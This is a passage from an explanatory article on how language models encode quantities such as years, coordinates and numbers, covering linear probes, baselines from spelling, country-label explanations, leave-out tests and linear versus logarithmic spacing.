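# How language models represent time, space and magnitude: linear readout, logarithmic scale, curvature and control

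## How a quantity can be stored in activations, and how this is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Along the way, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have found that they can often estimate real-world quantities from a weighted sum of these numbers, such as the year a song came out, the latitude of a town or the population of a city.

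This reading can succeed with several different arrangements of the years. The network may space them evenly along a straight line, crowd some of them together, bend the line through several dimensions, or give each decade its own marker. Anyone who wants to change the quantity from outside, say to make a model treat a 1975 song as a 1985 one, needs to know which arrangement it uses. There is little reason to expect that shifting the activations in one fixed direction will work unless the values lie roughly along that direction.

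### Tokens, layers and a running example

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Meta released this model in 2023, and it is far behind current systems, but its weights are public and many of the experiments on quantities used it. Each layer computes an update from the vectors of the current token and earlier ones, then adds it to the current token's running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The value of the residual stream for one token after one layer is an activation, a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

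Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, feeds Llama 2 7B strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" and records the activation on the last token at every layer. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole string, because a layer can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The song came out in 1975, which the string doesn't mention, so if a researcher can recover the year from the activation, the network must have supplied it from its training. The example comes from a collection of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) compiled for *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They added the creators' names because many titles are generic.

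### From present-or-absent features to quantities

Most of this research starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) repeats the company's 2022 framing, in which a representation is linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space". A feature here is some property of the input, such as the text being in French. Each feature i has a vector Wᵢ, and the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. This description is nearly complete for a property that a text either has or lacks. French text adds the French vector, other text does not, and a threshold separates the two.

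*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its title phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper, which used it for the idea that people encode numerical samples along an imagined number line. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples already count against the strong version. The weak one is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a given counterexample isn't one of the features they meant.

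The 2022 framing is incomplete for quantities because it doesn't settle what a vector's length means. A longer "release year" vector could mean a later year or a more definite presence of a date. The 2024 text from Anthropic leans toward the second reading. It treats scaling a vector as changing the feature's intensity, so a change in the value itself has to appear as a change of angle. But a network could just as well store the value in the vector's length.

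What one needs is a rule that assigns every value z a place φ(z) in activation space. Modell writes an activation as

x = φ(z) + η(ξ),

where z is the year and ξ stands for everything else about the song, such as its artist and genre. If φ is continuous and never gives two values the same place, the places together form the representation manifold: a curve for years, a surface for points on a map. The simplest rule is φ(z) = a + zv, a straight line with equal steps along one vector v. Put log z in place of z and the line stays straight while the steps shrink as z grows. Let the direction of travel change with z and the line becomes a curve.

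A full description of the rule therefore covers order (whether later years lie further along), spacing, range (whether a rule that holds for 1950 to 2020 also holds for 1000 BC) and sometimes wrap-around. How much of this matters depends on the kind of quantity. The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguishes nominal scales, which are only labels, from ordinal, interval and ratio scales. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that each type is defined by the set of transformations that turn one legitimate numbering into another, such as converting inches to centimetres. Stevens's list does not cover circular quantities.

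| Type | Example | What the numbers mean | Renumbering that loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Order only | Any increasing function |
| Interval | Calendar years | Order and relative size of gaps; the zero is arbitrary | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant |
| Ratio | Population | Also "twice as many", because zero means none | Multiply by a positive constant |
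| Circular | Weekdays, longitude | Distance around a loop | Move the starting point |

Consecutive years are always the same distance apart in time, but the gap between first and second place need not equal the gap between second and third. A logarithmic scale is a natural candidate for populations because it turns equal ratios into equal differences. A straight line does not suit weekdays, because numbering them from Monday as 1 to Sunday as 7 puts Sunday and Monday six steps apart even though they are neighbours. A circle with day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) keeps them adjacent, but it takes two dimensions. Engels and colleagues reported such circles for weekdays and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), and Lee and colleagues list them among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis.

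### Probes, components and swaps

A linear probe is a regression that a researcher fits after training, leaving the network itself alone. Take n songs, stack their activations at one layer into a matrix A with n rows and 4,096 columns, and put the release years in a column Y. Gurnee and Tegmark find the weights by ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, a model with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the training songs, so researchers tune λ by cross-validation on those songs. The prediction for a new song is its activation times Ŵ, plus a constant unless the researcher has centred the data first.

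Only songs that played no part in the fit count towards the score, and even the split takes some care. Gurnee and Tegmark keep each creator's works on one side of it. Otherwise a probe fitted on nine Queen songs could place a tenth from the band's name alone. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the predicted year and ȳ the mean. Perfect prediction gives 1, guessing the mean every time gives 0, and anything worse than that comes out negative. An R² of 0.9 sounds close to perfect. For songs spread evenly over 1950 to 2020, whose standard deviation is about 20 years, it still leaves a typical error of a little over six years.

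Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. If a network places four towns with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 inhabitants at equal steps along a line, the rank correlation between position and population is 1, but the best linear prediction of population from position has an R² of only 0.68. Predicting the logarithm of population instead raises R² to 1. A low R² with a high rank correlation is therefore often a sign of unexpected spacing, which is a reason to let linear readout include a fixed function of the quantity, such as its logarithm.

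Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. It uses no labels, so if songs line up by year along an early component, that is good evidence that time accounts for much of the difference between activations. Often they will not line up this way. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several components grouped the entries by type of entity. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that ranking directions by variance depends on how length is measured in activation space, so stretching some coordinates can change the ranking. Discarding the later components as noise is also risky because, as Anthropic suspects, they may be essential to the geometry.

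Partial least squares (PLS) uses the label to choose its directions. The first is the direction along which the activations covary most with the year. For centred data, this is AᵀY scaled to unit length. PLS finds later directions by repeating the search on what remains. It can find a date direction even where dates account for little of the variance. In thousands of dimensions, it will also find a plausible-looking direction in pure noise, so it must be tested on held-out songs, as ridge regression must. As λ grows, the direction of the ridge weights approaches that of AᵀY, the first PLS direction.

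Everything so far only observes. Activation patching intervenes. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt about one song and a base prompt about another, copies the source activation at a chosen layer and token into the base run, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the year in the model's answer moves to that of the source song, the copied numbers carried something the later layers act on. But a whole activation brings the artist and the genre along with the year, so a tighter experiment swaps only part of it. Lee and colleagues give the formula for one such method:

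h_base ← Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + ΠR h_source].

Here R is a rotation of the activation space that the researcher fits, and Π selects a set of the rotated coordinates. The procedure rotates both the base and source activations, replaces the selected coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back.

### Decoding, straightness, use and control

Work in this area often fails to distinguish four claims about a quantity: that an observer can decode it from activations, that the network encodes it along a straight line, that the network uses it, and that adding a vector to the activations changes it. None of these claims is enough to establish the next.

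The most modest claim is that z can be decoded, meaning that there are weights w and a constant b for which w·x + b comes close to z. Lee and colleagues argue that even this claim is well defined only once the researcher has fixed the model, layer, dataset, feature and tolerated error. The choice of feature can decide the outcome. They describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear probes for "black or white" reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99 per cent.

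Saying that a quantity is stored along a straight line, φ(z) = a + g(z)v with g increasing and v fixed, is a much stronger claim than saying that a linear probe can read it. Suppose a network stored only the decade of each song, using seven markers in unrelated directions, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. A probe could weight each marker by the midpoint of its decade. If the songs were spread evenly over the seventy years, the remaining error would be the variance within a decade, which is one forty-ninth of the total, so R² would be about 0.98 even though the markers don't lie along a line. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the same worry about latitude, which a probe could assemble from markers for countries. A curved representation can also score well, because the probe constrains only the part of φ(z) that lies along w.

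A linear probe can recover a quantity from activations even if the model's later computation doesn't depend on it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and criticise the literature for conflating them. A probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the target. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that if French text is disproportionately about men, a probe for French would absorb some information about gender. A probe for release years could similarly rely on genre. Testing whether the model uses a represented year requires intervening on the representation and checking that the output changes as it would for a different year.

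Even if patching shows that a network uses a stored year, adding a vector may not change that year as intended. Patching swaps in activations that the network itself produced for another song, whereas adding a vector may create an activation that no song would produce. Park and colleagues prove a link between readout and control, but for binary concepts. Under their definitions, adding more of the right vector makes "queen" steadily more likely relative to "king". This doesn't guarantee that an edit meant to change a year to 1985 will stop there rather than continue to 2005. Their theorems also concern the final layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, while experimenters mostly find that steering is strongest in the middle layers.

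A probe's weights are not a steering vector, even though both are lists of 4,096 numbers. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the year lies along v = (1, 0) and the song's language along u = (1, 1). To read the year without interference from the language, a probe needs the weights w = (1, −1), which give 1 on v and 0 on u. Since w = 2v − u, adding w to an activation moves the year by two units rather than the expected one, and also shifts the language. Yao and colleagues prove that converting between probe weights and steering vectors requires a choice of how to measure lengths and angles, which the vector space alone does not provide. The vector v can be estimated by regressing in the opposite direction, from years to activations, as Modell does. When language and year are independent, this regression recovers v, and so does the first PLS direction.

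"Adding a vector" can mean two things. Modell steers with a separate vector for each target year, taken from a fitted curve. Linear control is stricter because multiples of one fixed vector must work for every year. If a model responds to the separate vectors, that is evidence that it uses the stored quantity, but it may still fail to respond properly to multiples of a single vector.

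## Reading years and coordinates with linear probes

Most research on reading places and dates from activations starts from a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark. They fitted linear probes to the Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and to Pythia, a family of smaller open models (160 million to 6.9 billion). They concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and time and "possess basic ingredients of a world model". Both model families are now old, but researchers still use the study's data, and two who returned to it in 2026 reached more cautious conclusions.

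### Six datasets and their scores

Three of the datasets contain places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark took the world places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They kept only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, a rough guide to which places a model might have learned about. The American set adds counties, postcodes and colleges, and the New York set lists schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The other three contain people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books from the running example, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

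They fitted a separate ridge regression to the last-token activations at each layer. These are the scores on unseen entries, 60 per cent of the way through each Llama 2 model:

| Dataset | Entries | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | R², 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
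| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Larger models did better on every dataset. Within each model, the scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Pythia did much worse than Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the cause is the training data, which came to 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for Llama 2.

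The nonlinear probe is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with 256 hidden units. It beat the linear probe in nine of the eighteen pairings of model and dataset, and never by more than 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that the representations are linear, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The results support only the weaker wording, since a linear probe can also do well on a curve or on a set of markers. On headlines with the 7B model, the MLP scored 0.467 and the linear probe 0.564. An MLP can closely imitate a linear function, so a gap that size suggests overfitting, and matching an overfitted probe is weak evidence of linearity.

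Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving a place name made almost no difference to the 70B model's probe scores, which suggests that the model works out location from the name whether or not it is asked to. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, probing a full stop added at the end worked better than probing the last word.

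### Hints in the names

Some of this accuracy can be achieved from the place names alone, without a language model. About a quarter of the world place names originally included a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark reworded these in the style of "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe wouldn't read from the state's name, but the state is still in the text.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such hints go. The method describes each name only by how often each run of two to four characters occurs in it, fits several kinds of regression to those counts, and scores the chosen one on the published test entries. Spelling alone gave an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places, 0.60 for historical figures and 0.45 for headlines. Garg then asked how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the published probes covered:

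U = (R²_probe − R²_spelling) / (1 − R²_spelling).

For world places, a regression on the letters of the names already reaches an R² of 0.61. Probes on the activations explain 0.70 of the remaining variance with the 7B model and 0.77 with the 70B model, so the activations clearly contain geographic information that a regression can't pick up from the letters. Still, the 70B probe's R² of 0.91 is less impressive when compared with 0.61 instead of zero.

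On New York, neither the 7B nor the 70B model clearly beats spelling, which scores 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The 7B model's 0.22 is below that interval, and the 70B model's 0.36 is within it. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the largest model's improvement on New York as a sign that big enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. But the strings include borough names and numbers, and Garg points out that larger models may just make better use of such cues.

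The results for songs, films and books are the hardest to attribute to spelling, which explains only 0.16 of the variance in their release years. This is possibly because the split keeps each creator's works together, so a regression can't use spelling cues from one Queen song to predict the year of another.

### A map made of country labels

Under the main rival explanation, the model has geographic information but no coordinates. Suppose the network has a unit vector u_c for each country c, orthogonal to every other country's vector, and adds it to the activation of any place in that country. All the country vectors are then equally far apart, so France's vector is no nearer to Spain's than to Japan's.

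Now fit a probe for latitude. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the best weights are

w = Σ_c ℓ_c u_c,

where ℓ_c is the average latitude of the training places in country c. For any French town, w·u_France = ℓ_France, or about 47 degrees. The probe predicts 47 for Lille and 47 for Marseille. Fit another probe for longitude, plot the two predictions against each other, and a map of the world appears, with each country shrunk to a point near its centre. Random variation in the activations would spread each point into a cloud that could easily pass for a country. The network supplied the membership, and the researcher's labels supplied all of the geography.

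Such a probe would score very well. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted each test place from the average coordinates of its true country and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe in the table. For historical figures, predicting the average year of death for each person's century gave an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places, because a century is a small part of a range of almost 3,000 years. Barenholtz's own probes on Llama 2 7B reproduced the published results, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, where the median error was 95 years. A high R² on these datasets therefore can't show that a model encodes anything finer than country or century.

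### Leaving out countries, centuries and continents

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the country objection themselves and tested it by leaving whole blocks out of the training data. They measured proximity error, which is the share of all entries whose predictions land closer to a place's true location than the place's own prediction does. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike an error in kilometres, this measure adjusts for how densely places are clustered, since a 500 km error matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia.

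The table gives their results for the 70B model. The last two columns give the errors when they repeated the test leaving out one type of entry at a time, such as natural landmarks or books.

| Dataset | Block | Error with block in training | Error with block left out | Error with type in training | Error with type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
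| US | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films, books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The world result rules out the simplest version of the country explanation. Ridge weights are a combination of training activations, so if no training place is in Spain and the Spain vector is at right angles to everything else, the probe's weight along that vector is exactly zero. The probe would then make the same uninformed prediction for every Spanish town. The measured error of 0.164 is far lower than such predictions would give. In New York, however, leaving out a borough raised the error to 0.433, close to guessing.

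The error for the world still more than doubled, and the plots of individual countries suggest why. Gurnee and Tegmark compared the predicted centre of each left-out country with its true centre and found that the direction was about right but the position was wrong. They infer that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe has to memorise how to convert it into degrees. Without examples from a country, the probe gets the conversion wrong there.

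However, a hierarchy of labels would produce the same pattern. Suppose a Spanish town's activation contains a Spain vector and a Western Europe vector that it shares with French and Portuguese towns. If Spain is left out of training, the probe gives no weight to the Spain vector but still learns a sensible weight for Western Europe from the neighbouring countries. It then places Spanish towns in Western Europe, in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but probably too close to France. The shared features preserve relative position, while absolute position is less accurate without a weight for the Spain vector. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that such a hierarchy could explain their results, and they call the test weak evidence.

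Leaving out a century barely changed the error for historical figures, but this was an easy test because the training data still included the centuries before and after it. Barenholtz tested wider gaps by leaving out each of five continents in turn. The Llama 2 7B probe then did worse than always guessing the average, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. It misplaced the typical location in the Americas by about 152 degrees of longitude.

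Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and tested probes on periods left out of training. For deaths between 1386 and 1599, a period with training data on both sides, the median error was 108 years, close to the 101 years for a random split of the whole set. For the earliest period, which ends in 1150, the median error was 509 years. The probes interpolate reasonably well between dates in their training data but extrapolate badly beyond them.

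The tests on entry types address a related worry, that a probe might be adding up one latitude direction for cities and an unrelated one for lakes. If so, a probe trained only on other kinds of places should fail on lakes. Probes mostly still worked on the types left out of training, except for songs, films and books, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. Even there the rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the left-out works in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark think its dates for them were too early or too late overall because the types are not evenly spread over time.

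To limit how much the probe could memorise, they also fitted it on a small number of principal components. As they added components, rank correlation rose quickly and R² rose much more slowly. They take the gap to mean that the model represents space and time explicitly, in directions with enough variance to rank in the top dozen, while the probe needs extra weights to convert to degrees and dates. Country labels could produce much the same pattern. In Barenholtz's data, country membership alone accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in place activations, so it could well appear in the leading components too.

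### Position inside a country

To test whether activations encode location beyond a place's country, Barenholtz predicted each activation from the country, subtracted that prediction and fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² fell to 0.01 or less. This result is not decisive, because even a perfect probe could not have scored much higher when only 3 or 4 per cent of the variance in coordinates lies within countries.

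Correlations within countries are more informative. The new probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and with true longitude at 0.53. The original probe's correlations were only 0.35 and 0.23, presumably because it was fitted almost entirely to differences between countries, where most of the error lies. Llama 2 7B therefore carries some information about where a place is within its country. For historical figures, the correlation within centuries was just 0.13, so there is very little sign of a timeline finer than a century.

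Barenholtz doubts that even the coarse structure requires an internal map. Fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, computed from surrounding words and links without a language model, gave an R² of 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.82 for Llama 2 7B on the same people. For coordinates, the vectors gave an R² of 0.79 and the model roughly 0.9, with median errors of about 2,450 km and 760 km. The vectors have an advantage because someone has already worked out which person or place each name refers to. Still, they show that word associations alone can produce a respectable score.

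Gurnee and Tegmark's own guess about the underlying structure is a "discretized hierarchical mesh". In a single layer of such a mesh, the network has reference points p₁, p₂, … on the map, each with its own vector v₁, v₂, …. It represents a place as a blend of the nearest ones. If the place is at p = Σ αⱼpⱼ, with blending weights αⱼ that add up to 1, then the activation contains Σ αⱼvⱼ. A probe whose weights satisfy w·vⱼ = latitude of pⱼ will return

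w·Σ αⱼvⱼ = Σ αⱼ × (latitude of pⱼ) = latitude of p.

The readout for a town halfway between reference points at 40 and 50 degrees is 45 degrees. A country label is a crude case in which one reference point has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. The full mesh would have several layers, from continents down to neighbourhoods, and Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more reference points and more layers.

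The mesh would explain why some information about position remains within countries, and why the probe does so much worse when a region is left out of its training data, since it never learns the latitudes of that region's reference points. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured this but did not test it, though Modell later found features in Llama 2 7B that respond to particular US states and decades. If the conjecture is right, a linear probe reads latitude correctly even though the network has no single direction for latitude.

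### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark examined individual neurons to find out whether the model uses what the probes read. Each layer has more than ten thousand neurons. Roughly, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation's components, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights, and found several that track location or date quite well across all types of entry. For example, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7B model correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

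They call these neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned and uses space and time, because next-token prediction alone produced them. The model did learn the weights without the researchers' labels, although the researchers used those labels to find the neurons. A neuron with input weights like these is sensitive to the direction that the probe found. Establishing whether its output affects the model's answers requires an intervention, and the interventions in the paper's appendix are small.

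In one experiment, the researchers gave the 7B model prompts consisting of a title, its creator and the words "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They set neuron 3610 to the same value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and measured the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing the value could change the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tested. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with nine other neurons from the same layer.

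This shows that the neuron can influence a date. But the experiment used only three titles, and a pinned value may lie well outside the neuron's range on ordinary text. The experiment also doesn't establish a rule linking the value to the year, which would be needed to set a specific year such as 1985.

In the other experiment, they set one neuron at a time to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where its next-token loss increased most. For one space neuron, most were climate descriptions, such as the code for a tropical savanna. For another, many were phrases like "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the next word is "Europe". For a time neuron, the largest increase was at an album title after a mention of a single from June 1993. The loss there rose by 2.25, so the correct token had about a tenth of its former probability, assuming the usual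 natural-log units.

The examples fit the labels "space" and "time" only loosely. Of the twenty contexts listed for the two time neurons, just two involve predicting part of a year. Most of the others involve names and titles, often in passages about 1990s pop. These neurons may help the model recall things from a period without representing the date itself. Gurnee and Tegmark also selected the worst contexts after the fact and list no comparable results for other neurons, so it's hard to say how unusual the damage is.

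Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested more directly whether models use their spatial representations. They intervened on these representations in two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and found effects on next-word prediction and on a task that depends on location. This is better evidence of use than the evidence from a few neurons, but it doesn't show that one can make a model place a city at a chosen latitude.

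### Model size and region

Two years before the Llama 2 study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) reported unimpressive results from probing BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. With linear probes, the average error ranged from 3,077 km for the large version of BERT to 4,498 km for GPT-2. Probes fitted to shuffled coordinates were off by about 7,000 km, so the models had learned something, but usually little more than the continent. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, had the second-lowest error, 3,447 km. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed these results to the models' small size, since the largest had 345 million parameters.

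Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, studied the model sizes in between. They tested about ten model families on the world places from the 2023 study and found that R² rises steadily with size in all of them. Size isn't the only factor, since the large version of BERT, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times as big.

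Larger models have longer activations, which give a probe more weights, so some of the improvement could come from the probe. Godey and colleagues tried to exclude this by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which didn't improve the scores. But for ridge regression, duplicating every column is the same as halving the penalty, so this check could hardly have shown an improvement. Barenholtz used a better check, compressing the activations of Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B to 300 components each. The scores for latitude were 0.74 and 0.86, almost as far apart as before compression.

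In Godey and colleagues' results for Pythia, errors fell on every continent as models grew, but the gaps between continents did not close by much. In the model they mapped, errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. They also measured how unequal the errors were between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has the same error and rises as the error concentrates in a few. The coefficient was higher for larger models.

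Godey and colleagues describe the larger models as more biased for this reason, but the Gini coefficient measures relative differences. Suppose the errors in two regions fall from 10 and 20 to 4 and 12. Both errors are smaller and the gap between them has narrowed from 10 to 8, but the second error has gone from twice the first to three times the first. Predictions for places in the poorly served countries can therefore improve with scale even as their errors grow relative to those elsewhere.

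Training text probably accounts for some of the unevenness. Godey and colleagues counted country names in a sample of the Pile, Pythia's training data, and found smaller errors for places in countries named more often. The correlation was mild, and not statistically significant for the smallest model. Errors were also larger for southern places, though less so in bigger models, and a place's population made no difference. The test data are skewed the same way, because Gurnee and Tegmark used only English Wikipedia. They noticed, for example, far more railway stations in Britain than in any other country.

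### Newer models

None of the more recent studies simply repeats the 2023 experiment on a current model. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) builds on that experiment but applies linear probes to economic statistics. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) covers models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemma families and finds that coordinates are easier to recover after tuning with explicit location information. Its probes are MLPs, so the result doesn't show whether a linear probe would have been enough.

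*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) compares linear and nonlinear probes on models that include Llama 3.2 1B. Linear probes could recover the coordinates of points of interest, but nonlinear ones were more accurate. In the 2023 study, neither kind was consistently better. Linear probes did very badly at estimating the distance between two points from both activations together, with an R² of 0.20. This failure is not evidence against linear coordinates, because distance is the square root of a sum of squared differences, which a weighted sum would struggle to estimate even if both positions were perfectly readable.

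In the most recent work, *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) did not train a probe. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. They chose a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, added up the differences between their vectors to get an axis, and ranked all the other texts by how closely their vectors aligned with it. This method needs only the model's output, so it gives no information about the inner layers.

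The rankings' score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, three pairs of speeches gave a τ of 0.79 with one model and 0.59 with another. For famous places, two pairs gave a τ of 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude, so about 81 and 90 per cent of all pairs were in the right order.

This bears on the country objection because an axis built from two pairs of places can't contain a separately fitted latitude for each country, so the ordering has to come from the vectors themselves. That ordering could still reflect regional associations. For instance, the Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, and Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that its replicas around the world or the ordinary words in its name may be the reason.

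Feuerstein and colleagues' results for time have the same limit as Barenholtz's. On daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, an axis ordered dates well between its two ends but not beyond them, and an axis built from nearby dates worked better than one built for the whole period. They conclude that the axis tracks how the content of the news changed over a particular period, rather than representing time in general.

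Longitude wraps around the globe. To test whether the embeddings reflect this, the researchers split populated places into three stretches. The rank correlation τ was 0.848 from Tokyo eastwards to Manhattan, a stretch that crosses the jump from +180 to −180 degrees, compared with 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo. The researchers think this may indicate a circular representation. A circle would produce that result, but so would any arrangement in which neighbouring regions have similar vectors, and the text for each place included its country's name. τ also measures only the order of the values, not how far apart they are.

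## Order and spacing: is the internal scale linear or logarithmic?

The rank scores for news dates and longitudes measure only order, so they would be just as high if the embeddings put recent years ten times as far apart as earlier ones. But the spacing matters to anyone who wants to change a quantity. A move of a given length adds a fixed amount on a linear scale but multiplies by a fixed factor on a logarithmic one, where a move that turns 10 into 20 also turns 1,000 into 2,000.

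Most studies of spacing use plain numbers because researchers can choose the values freely. Their conclusions range from linear spacing to spacing more compressed than logarithmic, and much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

### What a probe score reveals about spacing

Suppose a model represents each value z as a point on a straight line, φ(z) = a + g(z)v. The points are in order if g(z) always rises with z. The spacing is linear if g(z) = cz for some constant c > 0, so that 1 and 2 are as far apart as 999 and 1,000. The spacing is logarithmic if g(z) = c log z, so that 1 and 2 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000. Both scales preserve order, as do many others, such as the square root.

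A good probe score doesn't tell these scales apart. Take a purely logarithmic axis and fit a linear probe for x itself. With only that axis to read from, the best possible R² is the squared correlation between x and log x. For values spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, with natural logarithms, this is

R² = Cov(x, log x)² / (Var(x) × Var(log x)) = 246.8² / (83,167 × 0.952) ≈ 0.77.

A logarithmic axis predicts x with an R² of 0.77, and an evenly spaced axis predicts log x equally well, so a score that high is not evidence of equal spacing. In real activations, a probe with thousands of weights can also draw on other directions and may recover both x and log x almost perfectly.

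Linear and logarithmic scales are practically the same over a narrow range. The year number grows by less than 4 per cent from 1950 to 2020, and a logarithm is almost straight over so small a change. A purely logarithmic axis would predict the year with an R² above 0.9999, so no probe on the songs, films and books could detect the difference.

Years raise another problem because a logarithmic scale needs a meaningful zero, and the calendar's zero is arbitrary. Dates before it, such as 1000 BC, have no logarithm. Anyone who claims that a model represents years logarithmically therefore has to specify the origin. One natural choice is to measure distance from the present, log(2025 − year). On that scale, the five years from 2015 to 2020 cover the same distance as the thirty-five from 1955 to 1990, because in both cases the distance from 2025 halves. For the same 1950 to 2020 range, such an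 axis predicts the year with an R² of about 0.91. Depending on the origin, a logarithmic scale for years can therefore be indistinguishable from a linear one or clearly different from it.

### Linear probes for a logarithm

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) uses "linearly" to describe the readout, in which a weighted sum of the activation gives the logarithm of the number. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, 1,000 questions for each length, and fitted ridge probes at every layer. In all their experiments, the probes predicted log₂(x), because ordinary regression is unreliable over such a wide range. They never tested whether the numbers themselves are evenly spaced, although the title may suggest that they are.

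Zhu and colleagues' probes reached a very high R² from the first layer onwards. Much of this can come from the number of digits alone. With equal numbers of questions at each length from two to ten digits, the variance in log₁₀(x) between lengths is about 6.67. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, the variance within a length is about 0.07. A probe that detected only length would therefore have an R² of 6.67/6.74, or 0.99. At the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions did fall into horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they were close to the true values, so the middle layers carry more than length, though R² is a poor measure of how much more.

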